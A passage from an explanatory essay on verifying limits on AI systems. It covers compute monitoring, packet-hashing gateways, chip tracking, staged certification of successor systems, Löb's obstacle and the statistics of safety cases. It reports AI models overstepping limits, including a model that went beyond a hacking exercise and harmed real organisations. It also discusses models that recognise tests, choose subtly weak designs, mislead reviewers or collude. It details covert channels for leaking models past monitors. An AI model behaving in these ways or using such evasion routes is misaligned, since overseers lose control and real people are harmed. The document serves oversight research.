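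The verifier can test the monitor by having the operator run some training openly. This exposed the honest mistake, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the known training. It would not expose the 90 seconds of secret training, because the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of undisguised training afterwards. The test therefore has to resemble the disguised work the verifier is worried about. The verifier also has to supervise the reference recordings and spread them over several days, since a monitor using a reference from one short session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

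Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector. The hardest disguise scored within 0.017 of the upper end of the plausible range for the threshold, on a scale where declared work scored from 0.39 to 0.68. An operator who could experiment with a copy of the detector might well close that gap. The experiment also used only one small model on one chip. A company that serves many models would have to record a reference for every kind of work it declares.

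Two earlier studies, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, took the more usual approach of giving a classifier labelled examples of training and other work. Both classifiers recognised ordinary training almost every time and detected it under most disguises, but did much worse on some disguises that weren't in their examples. The hardest to detect was a light form of fine-tuning mixed with other work. Kimpson's recordings don't include it, so they can't show whether the newer method detects it better. The alarms also mean different things. If an operator forgets to declare a weather simulation, Kimpson's monitor will probably raise an alarm, but a good classifier won't, because the simulation isn't training.

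### Recording what enters and leaves

A secret training run is much less useful if the operator can't get the results out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world.

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that the sender can choose freely and releases packets on a fixed schedule, since both could carry hidden messages.
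2. It computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only these to the verifier.
3. The operator stores the contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and compares the result with the record. The verifier doesn't see the data.

The operator can't substitute different data later because the hashes wouldn't match. The verifier can also check a small random sample of the records. If the operator falsifies one record in a thousand, a verifier who makes 3,200 checks has a 96% chance of catching it, however many records there are. The formula is the same as for repeated attempts at a problem.

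Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that the gateway sends only hashes. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

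Some information will still get out, because the facility has to tolerate some mismatches when it repeats a language model's work. Small differences in arithmetic can change the output. An operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating the work more exactly would shrink this leak, and engineers have already made some systems fully repeatable.

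A much smaller leak is harder to remove. The operator could send out about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte model would take more than 20 million years, but sending a 1,000-character description of a better training method would take about eight days. The gateway is therefore much better at containing a secretly trained model than a secret discovery.

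Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect that a small team would need a few months to demonstrate it. The device requires inspectors to make sure that the data centre has no other connection, such as a hidden radio.

### Chips that nobody has declared

All these methods require the verifier to know where the chips are. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking each chip from the factory would work, and that governments could halt production if it didn't.

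Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the other 4.5 million, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for.

A verifier could look for data centres, and larger ones are easier to spot. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a data centre with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out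 hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

These sizes matter because some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, although the largest training runs have used more. An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so at 40% of that speed it performs about 4 × 10^14 per second. A hidden site with 10,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months, and one with 1,000 would reach 10^25 in the same time. As training becomes more efficient, smaller sites will be enough to reach a given capability. An operator might also split the work among several sites, since startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

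*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could secretly train large models under the sea and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the sites.

Monitoring the declared chips is still worthwhile. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that monitoring can't stop a secret laboratory from inventing and using a better algorithm, but can keep that algorithm off the monitored chips, which would probably include those in all the largest data centres. Whistleblowers could help detect its use elsewhere, though a small site has fewer employees who might report it.

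### Privacy, back doors and the off switch

Businesses may object that monitoring exposes trade secrets and customers' conversations. Designers respond by letting the verifier see as little as possible. A guarantee processor would check the rules inside the device and report only the result, and Cankaya and colleagues' verifier receives only hashes. Dalrymple (davidad) wants flexHEG hardware to rule out hidden surveillance. Limiting what the verifier sees protects secrets from it, but under the gateway scheme the operator must still keep a full record of customers' conversations for as long as the agreement requires, even if it would otherwise have deleted them.

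Back doors are a harder problem, because one country could hide one in a device another country relies on. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They recommend open designs, and ideally a joint project in which each side has to justify every choice. If rivals can't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the extra cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10%.

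Publishing a device's design isn't enough to make the device trustworthy, since a factory could make something different. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single method of checking chip manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary, so they rely on optical splitters, which are much simpler than processors. But a splitter can only help someone observe a data centre, and a device that stops chips needs either a processor that both sides trust or two processors that check each other.

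If one government issued the tokens, it could use the off switch to shut down another country's AI industry during an unrelated dispute. An attacker might do the same by triggering the tamper protection, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that parts designed to destroy a chip could be used for sabotage. An AI system like Omohundro's chess robot would also have a reason to steal the keys used to sign tokens, because more tokens would let it play more chess.

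Petrie and Aarne propose sharing control, so that changes to the rules require approval from several parties. Suppose *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs signatures from *m* of them. Any *m* governments can keep the chips running, and any *n* − *m* + 1 can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If there are five governments and all must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips. If only three must sign, no government can do this alone, but three can cut off the other two or allow a training run over their objections. Longer licences would give the governments time to resolve a dispute before any chips stopped, but would make a shutdown too slow for an emergency.

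## Using each limited system to build and check the next

Policies, monitors, budgets and attestation can confine a single AI system. Omohundro also wanted the confined system, S1, to help build its less limited successor, S2. S1 would supply designs, specifications and proofs, and people would decide which to accept.

### What S1 hands over

No single check covers everything that passes from S1 to S2:

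| What S1 supplies | How people can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that S2's software keeps its limits | A proof checker tests every step | Whether the specification and the model are right |
| Code for S2's monitor and meter | The same checker, if the proof covers the machine code | Whether the processor behaves as the model describes |
| Specification of S2's limits | People read it and try it on examples | Cases nobody thought of |
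| Description of S2's hardware and surroundings | Measurements and tests | Effects nobody measured |
| Design for a new chip | Proofs about the design, inspection of finished chips | Changes during manufacture |
| S2's neural network | Tests of its behaviour | Behaviour outside the tests |
| Models of human values and governance | People's own judgment | Whether that judgment is good |

The proof is the easiest item to accept from an untrusted system because, as with proof-carrying code, a computer can check it without trusting its source. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this to single actions. To book a hotel, an agent must write a proof that the booking satisfies every clause of a contract, such as a total budget of 2,000 euros and a minimum hotel rating. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before making the booking.

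The same division works for a system that rewrites itself. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent changes its own tools and its methods for finding proofs, but it cannot change the software that runs Lean and determines which theorems count as solved.

### A correct proof of an incomplete rule

A specification has no such checker, because nothing formal establishes that it is the right one. Suppose the company asks S1 to design S2, a new version of the report-writing agent that can also send calendar invitations. The new tool is invite(*t*, *a*), where *t* is the text and *a* the guest's address. S1 proposes this rule to protect the payroll:

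$$\forall n,m:\quad c_n=\mathrm{send}(m,a_2)\ \Rightarrow\ m \text{ contains no payroll data}$$

S1's proof covers each of the four tools. The tools for reading and writing files send no mail. The monitor blocks mail to the accountant whenever the context has a payroll mark. An invitation isn't a send call, so it can't break the rule. Every step is valid and the checker accepts the proof, but S2 can now put the whole salary table in an invitation to the accountant.

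The proof did cover the new tool, but the rule's wording made that case trivial. The company could rewrite the rule to cover "any call that delivers text to *a*₂", but someone would then have to list the calls that deliver text. A machine can prove that the new rule is at least as strict as the old one, but that proof doesn't show that it is strict enough. As Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, enforcement can't fix an agreement whose terms are wrong.

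Testing the checker helps somewhat. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) pairs each rule with deliberately broken versions of the system that the checker must reject. In Soni's software, for example, the checker found a four-step route around the monitor in a version built to contain one. Such tests expose a checker that accepts everything. They would expose the invitation leak only if someone built a version that leaks through invitations, and a person who had thought of that would probably have fixed the rule already.

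A better use of S1 might be to ask it for runs that obey the proposed rule but look wrong. The finance director can't read Lean, but would see the problem with a run that puts a salary table in a calendar invitation. S1 may miss or withhold some of these runs, so the company should give the same task to systems that had no part in writing the rule.

### Passing the limits on

Omohundro's fifth property, that no computation a system starts may violate the others, is a rule of inheritance. One way to enforce it is to make launching a new system an action that the monitor controls. The monitor releases launch(*Y*) only if the checker has accepted a proof that

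1. *Y* keeps the limits, and
2. *Y* can launch other systems only through this same check.

If S1 satisfies both conditions, so does every later generation of systems launched from it. Without the second condition, S2 could obey the limits itself but launch an S3 that has none. Limits on totals also require a budget shared by all the systems.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe software from Amazon that works along these lines for agents that write their own tools and start other agents. A new agent receives only the permissions that it requests and its parent also holds:

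$$g_{\text{child}}=g_{\text{parent}}\wedge g_{\text{request}}\ \le\ g_{\text{parent}}$$

If the parent may read the payroll and mail the director, and the child asks to read the payroll and mail the accountant, the child gets permission only to read the payroll. The researchers proved in Lean that this check never gives a child more authority than its parent. Another theorem covers the tools that agents write, which can use only operations the software has already admitted.

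The paper acknowledges limits to these results. The theorem about budgets covers one batch of loans from parent to children, but not later loans and repayments. A person can still widen a permission afterwards. There are theorems about individual checks but none about the whole system. The trusted base includes the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and the model provider's service.

Under strict inheritance, permissions can only stay the same or shrink from one generation to the next. But Omohundro's S2 is supposed to be less limited than S1, so people have to grant the extra permissions. The company therefore needs to separate the limits that every successor inherits, such as shutting down on command, from those that people may loosen, such as the token budget.

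Soni's system makes this separation. It may tighten its own policy automatically, but only a person can loosen it, and a fixed set of rules about actions applies to every release. Those rules held unchanged through six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Soni built both the system and the tests, and the central proof covers a simplified model with only 291 states.

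A tighter policy can be less safe. For example, letting fewer people send the shutdown command tightens the policy but makes the system harder to stop. The company therefore has to specify which rules a system may tighten.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose the company wants S1 to approve S2 without human help. S1 has to reason about S2 in general terms, for example by showing that S2 acts only when it has proved an action safe. S1 can't predict each of S2's actions. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that a system able to predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

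In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this, now called the Löbian obstacle. Let *T* be the formal theory in which both systems write their proofs, and let □φ mean "*T* has a proof of φ". S1's reasoning goes as follows:

1. S1 reads S2's code and proves that S2 takes an action *a* only if it has a proof that *a* is safe: does(*a*) → □safe(*a*).
2. S1 wants to conclude that S2's actions really are safe: does(*a*) → safe(*a*).
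3. To get from one to the other, S1 needs □safe(*a*) → safe(*a*), which means that if *T* proves an action safe, it is safe.
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* already proves φ.
5. S1 can therefore establish step 3 only for actions that *T* can already prove safe. It can't approve S2 in general, even if S2 is exactly as careful as S1.

Löb's proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself and is equivalent to □*L* → φ. If *T* proves *L*, then it also proves □*L*, because *T* can verify that the proof exists, and from *L* and □*L* it proves φ. *T* can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □*L* → □φ. Suppose that *T* also proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □*L* → φ, which is equivalent to *L*. So *T* proves *L*, therefore □*L*, and therefore φ.

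*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". Giving *T* an axiom that everything *T* proves is true wouldn't fix this, because *T* would then prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, be inconsistent. S2 could then prove that any action was safe.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how an agent can fail by trusting itself too much. The agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Since either outcome meets the goal, it decides it can wait. It repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

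They also describe two partial solutions. The first uses a ladder of theories, each able to prove that the theory below it is trustworthy. An agent that starts seven rungs above the base can approve a successor on the sixth rung, but after seven rewrites it reaches the base and can't approve another. The second solution uses an endless sequence of theories, each able to prove that the next is trustworthy, but only about statements of the form "for every time *t*, this checkable condition holds up to *t*". Their example of such a condition is "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world".

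Most of the limits in Omohundro's plan have this form because they are safety properties. The mail rule and the token cap both have it, if a computer can check any finite run for violations. "Someone eventually presses the button" does not, because it is a liveness property. The obstacle is therefore less severe for the limits this plan needs than for open-ended goals, even when a system approves its own successors.

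Other researchers try to change the kind of reasoning the agent uses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs enough to block the derivation of Löb's theorem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They prove under strong assumptions that certain idealised agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves, but they say that such theorems are far from giving practical advice. Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier probabilistic method ran into the button problem in almost the same form.

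### Why an outside checker avoids most of the obstacle

In the staged plan, S1 doesn't have to trust S2's reasoning, because S2 gives it a finished proof of a concrete statement, such as "this monitor releases no mail to the accountant while the context has a payroll mark". The statement is about the monitor's code, not about what S2 can prove, so step 3 does not arise.

People have to trust that the checker accepts only true statements. They can base this trust on outside evidence, from long experience with its axioms and comparisons with other checkers. Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from establishing its own reliability, but it doesn't prevent people from relying on the system. The fixed checker can test S2, S3 and S4 without approving a system of its own kind.

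The obstacle comes back if a successor tries to replace the checker. A faster checker is no problem, because S1 can prove that the new checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, which is a statement about two programs. A checker with new axioms may accept proofs of theorems that the old one can't prove, and the old one can't in general certify that these theorems are true, so people would have to decide whether to accept the axioms.

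*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a self-modifying programming system that allows some changes of this kind. Every change needs a proof that existing programs will behave as before. For example, the expression "(2 3 4)" originally had no meaning, and the system accepts a change that makes it multiply the numbers and give 24. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A program can also change the conditions for accepting changes, but only with the approval of a level above. The levels depend on a small proof checker that has to stay trustworthy, and Amin lists the logic of repeated self-modification as an open question.

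The obstacle also returns if S2's limits refer to S2's own proofs. Suppose S2 runs inside an Airlock that releases any action with a valid safety proof. To guarantee in advance that every released action will be safe, S1 would need to prove that whatever the Airlock's logic proves is true. If S1 uses the same logic, it can't prove this in general. Real checkers accept only proofs up to some length, and Levine lists as an open problem exactly how much proof length Löb's argument requires under such a bound.

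The simplest response is to prevent every successor from changing the checker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, and engineers now do this. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that improves its own research software, in a system that rejects any edit that changes even a single byte of a protected file. The drawback is that successors can't improve the protected part, and people have to maintain it.

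### How certification errors add up

A chain of stages gives more opportunities for mistakes than a single release. Suppose each certification is unsound with probability *q*, which means that it approves a system on the basis of a wrong specification, a wrong model or a faulty checker. If the errors are independent, the chance that *n* certifications in a row are all sound is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With *q* at 2% and ten stages, this is 0.98^10, or about 82%. After 34 stages it is about 50%. To keep it at 99% over ten stages, the company would need an error rate of about 0.1% per stage. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *q* for certifications like these.

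The errors probably won't be independent, because all ten certifications may use the same checker and the same description of the processor, and S1's mistakes can pass into S2's specification. In a small example from *Infinity Machine*, the grading software was outside the agent's reach, but the operator had written two graders that the agent could exploit, and they went unfixed for a full iteration. Any solution those graders scored in that time was subject to the same flaw.

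The whole chain can be more likely to be sound when its stages share one possible flaw than when they can fail independently. If the only possible error is in a checker that all ten stages share, and that checker has a 2% chance of being faulty, the chain has a 98% chance of being sound. But if the checker is faulty, all ten certifications are unsound, and repeating the check won't reveal the fault. Shared flaws also make a second review less valuable. Two independent reviewers who each miss 2% of errors would both miss only 0.04%, while two copies of one AI system may miss the same 2%. Levine also worries that AI systems able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for.

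Later stages may also have higher error rates. S2 is more capable than S1, so it can search harder for gaps, and its specification covers more tools. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point per stage, the chance that all ten certifications are sound is about 57%. Omohundro expected error rates to fall, because S1 would help design hardware that is easier to describe exactly. His plan depends on the guarantees improving faster than the systems get better at finding gaps.

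*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates, because the proofs start from assumed probabilities. The objection is right about the world model, which probably accounts for much of *q*, but it is weaker against a proof about a monitor's code.

An unsound certification doesn't always lead to harm. The company's agent might never think of putting salaries in an invitation, and a reviewer at the next stage might notice the omission. The reviewer is more likely to notice it if the company checks each specification against its original requirements rather than against the previous stage. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes a system that halts after every self-modification until someone verifies it again. The halts reduce how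 much the system can be used, and the verification could still be wrong.

### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

S1 has to be limited enough to be safe and capable enough to design S2. Nothing guarantees that any system is both. Requiring proofs makes the problem worse, because a system that needs a proof of safety before it acts has to give up safe actions whose proofs are too long to check. AI-written proofs have eased this limit for software, but not for actions whose effects nobody can model.

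A more capable S1 could affect the world through the people who read its work. Demski and colleagues warn that a system may remove its safeguards by influencing people as well as by rewriting its own code. A proof checker will reject a false proof, but it can't detect a misleading argument for loosening a limit. For example, S1 could truthfully state that the token cap delays a third of the reports without mentioning what the cap prevents.

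S1 could influence S2 even without arguing for its design. If a million designs would pass every check, S1's choice among them carries about 20 bits of information, and S1 might choose one with a weakness that the specification doesn't mention. The company could require the shortest design that passes, or choose at random among designs proposed by several unrelated systems. It could also refuse to read S1's explanations, although its engineers would then understand the design less well.

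The argument for bounded AI is that a system can be very capable at one kind of work without the abilities or access that would make it dangerous. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists even though it only makes predictions. Much of S1's technical work could be similarly narrow. A system that writes proofs needs a statement to prove and a way to return the answer, but not the internet, a memory of earlier jobs or any information about the company's staff. S1 could therefore have a large compute budget and almost no permitted actions. This weakens the dilemma considerably for proofs, since the checker makes it safe to use the answer without trusting S1.

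One reply is that the AI systems that now write very long proofs include general-purpose models such as Claude, which also know a lot about people and computer security. Restricting such a model to proofs limits what it can do from inside its enclosure, but it would still have its other abilities if it got out. Developers could try to train a narrower model, but it might lack some of the general knowledge that makes current models good at proofs.

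The same ability can also be both useful and dangerous. To prove that a program never crashes, a system has to consider the inputs that might crash it, and that skill would also help it find a gap in its own monitor.

Competition is another difficulty. Companies would have less reason to build unbounded systems if bounded ones provided most of the same benefits. But a single developer that wanted the remaining benefits could still build an unbounded system, so the argument holds only if the gap in usefulness is small or rules bind every developer.

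The case for bounded AI is weakest for the other job Omohundro gave the early systems, which was to model human values and forms of government. That work requires detailed knowledge of people, and no checker can verify that the result is right. People would have to judge it, and S1 could influence them.

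## What evidence justifies relaxing a limit

People can accept a proof from S1 without trusting S1, but they cannot use a proof to decide when to loosen a limit. The company with the report-writing agent faces a small version of this decision. After six months without a violation, it wants to let the agent mail the weekly report to a third address, at the company's bank, and to raise the limit on tokens per report from 200,000 to 400,000.

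### One gate, written out

A stage is a period under fixed conditions, so the company first has to write those conditions down:

| Part | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One fixed version of the language model | The same version |
| Permitted actions | Read company files, write reports, mail the director and the accountant | Also mail the bank |
| Compute budget | 200,000 tokens per report | 400,000 tokens per report |
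| Users | The finance department | The finance department |
| Monitoring | The monitor checks every tool call, and the director reads every report | Also, a second person reads the first 20 mails to the bank before they leave |

A change to any part starts a new stage, even if the company thinks of it as routine maintenance. The gate between these two stages could read as follows:

1. The condition is that, under the new limits, the agent sends confidential material to the wrong person in at most one report in 1,000.
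2. The evidence is a proof that the monitor applies the payroll rule to the bank's address, together with 3,000 test reports that contain no such mistake.
3. The finance director and the head of security decide, and either can refuse.
4. The agent returns to stage 1 if it sends confidential material to the wrong person, if the monitor stops running, or if the provider changes the model. It also returns after a year unless both people renew their decision.

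The six clean months can't replace the test reports, because the agent has never emailed the bank. The agent must have the new permissions during the tests, so the company runs the tests in a closed copy of its office, where email to the bank goes to a dummy mailbox. The agent must also have the new budget, because a larger budget gives it more attempts to reword an email that the monitor has refused.

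The yearly renewal follows a recommendation in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 240 documented testing practices. Where tests can't remove an uncertainty, the paper recommends naming an owner for it and stating a condition under which the approval expires.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the agent makes a mistake with the same probability *p* in every report, and one report has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* clean reports in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

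$$(1-p)^n=0.05\ \Longrightarrow\ p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system that fails more often than the bound would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time.

Six months of weekly work produces 26 reports. If all of them are clean, the upper bound on the rate of bad reports is about 11%, so the company's record is still compatible with one bad report every nine weeks. Supporting a rate of one in 1,000 requires 3,000 clean reports, or nearly 58 years of weekly work, so the company needs to run test copies in parallel.

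If a report can cost up to $5 at the old budget and $10 at the new one, 3,000 test reports at the new budget could cost $30,000, and checking each for ten minutes would take a person 500 hours. To allow one extra address, the company might reasonably settle for 300 tests without a mistake, which would support an error rate of at most 1%, or about one mistake in two years of weekly reports.

A service with a million runs a day needs far more evidence. 3,000 clean runs are compatible with as many as 1,000 failures a day, and it takes three million clean runs to support a claim of at most one failure a day. The same arithmetic applies to monitors. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its two benchmark tests, which is compatible with missing up to 0.9% of attacks. That bound holds only if future attacks resemble those in the tests.

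A developer can also pass a gate like this by trying often enough. An agent that fails on one report in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a mistake. If the developer submits 20 slightly different agents with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The rules for the gate should therefore take earlier attempts into account and require more evidence after each failure. Fixing a fault also changes the system, so clean runs from before the fix no longer count in full.

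### When 3,000 runs are fewer than 3,000 trials

The bound assumes that the test runs are independent and that real use resembles them. Suppose the company builds its 3,000 test reports from 100 weeks of old files, using each week's files 30 times. If the same files always lead to the same result, the company has run only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

Conditions also change after the tests. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. Errors can also build up within a single run, so the failure rate for single steps may be a poor guide to how often a 40-step run fails.

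Once employees learn that the agent can mail the bank, some will ask it to send things the tests didn't cover. The failure rate under attack also depends on how long an attacker keeps rewording messages.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had given it internet access and run it without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models, so the 21% rate is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Forty-three runs were enough to find a failure this common, but a failure that occurs in 1% of runs would have had about a 65% chance of not appearing at all.

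Newer models behaved better in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have detected that they were being tested.

The difference matters a great deal for a gate. Suppose a system always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *r* of them. Only the other runs provide evidence about how it behaves in real use, so the bound becomes

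$$p\ \lesssim\ \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

With 3,000 clean runs and *r*, the share of tests the system recognises, at 90%, the bound is 1%. If the system recognises every test, the clean runs provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Evaluators cannot estimate *r* from the results, because a safe system and one that recognises every test would both pass every test.

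Testers may also miss some of the failures that occur. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of test runs for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases of similar severity. The wider search is much better evidence, although it relies on one version of Claude to recognise misconduct by another.

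### Safety cases with an operating range

Engineers write safety cases to justify the use of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For the company's agent, the claim is that it makes one mistake in 1,000 reports, the evidence is the clean tests, and the argument has to show why the tests resemble real weeks.

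For AI agents, Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest of the three parts of a safety case. A company can state a precise claim and collect thousands of clean runs without having a good reason to think that the runs support the claim. Lee and colleagues add that many companies rent their model from a provider that may change it without notice. If the model changes, the safety case no longer describes the system in use.

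The company can respond by restricting its claim to an operating range that the tests covered, such as reports based on at most 60 files, in tested formats, with the tested version of the model. Outside this range, the software switches to a fallback in which the agent saves a draft and the director finishes the report. Richard and colleagues think that such narrow claims can still be supported for AI agents if the testing methods mature, but that broad claims about a whole system can't.

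The check on the range then becomes part of the safety case. Suppose 2% of real reports fall outside the range and the software misses one in ten of these. The agent then handles 0.2% of reports in untested conditions with no fallback. If it might fail in all of them, the overall bound is about

$$0.1\%+0.2\%=0.3\%$$

Most of the risk now comes from the range check, so the company should improve that check before running more tests. A check on file counts and version numbers can be exact, but a check for "unusual content" would need a classifier that makes its own mistakes. The fallback also has to be safe. Saving a draft is harmless, but a drone that switches off its motors in an unfamiliar situation may fall on someone.

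A range can also specify which models an argument covers. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) judged that its argument also covered Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

### What a formal limit removes from the case

If the company's agent had a web browser and a command line, its safety case would have to explain why the agent won't delete the accounts, publish files, move money, contact strangers or start copies of itself. Most of these actions would rarely come up in ordinary reports, so clean test runs would provide little evidence about them, and each would need tests designed to provoke it.

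When the system has only three tools and a monitor, the safety case can rule out all other actions with one argument. The policy forbids them, a proof shows that the monitor enforces the policy, and tests support the description of the machine the monitor runs on. The company can then focus its testing on the remaining risks, such as wrong figures and confidential text in permitted emails.

The proof also holds if the agent recognises tests and behaves differently outside them, because it covers every tool call the agent could make.

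*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of argument that safety cases for advanced AI typically use. An inability argument is that the system can't do the harmful thing. A control argument, the kind that formal limits supply, is that safeguards would stop the system even if it could. An alignment argument is that the system is unlikely to try.

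### What companies have promised

After the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Ideally, such a framework pairs levels of measured danger with levels of measured protection. When danger reaches one level, the company must reach the matching level of protection or pause.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore doesn't depend on unsolved scientific problems.

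The frameworks were weak on most of what a gate needs. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. It was often unclear who made the final decision or who could veto it. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which would allow all their standards to fall together.

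These scores show whether a company's documents contain a commitment, but don't measure how good the commitment is or how the company behaves. A company with a vague framework may still make careful decisions, but outsiders can't predict them or tell afterwards whether the company kept its commitments. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, which may encourage companies to promise less.

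Anthropic has since changed its policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin charged that the third version had abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a rule written years in advance may fit the situation badly. But if a gate doesn't specify what happens when the evidence is missing, people under commercial pressure will decide at the time.

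A numerical condition also leaves room for judgment. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. A cautious rule would treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole plausible range lay below it.

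METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

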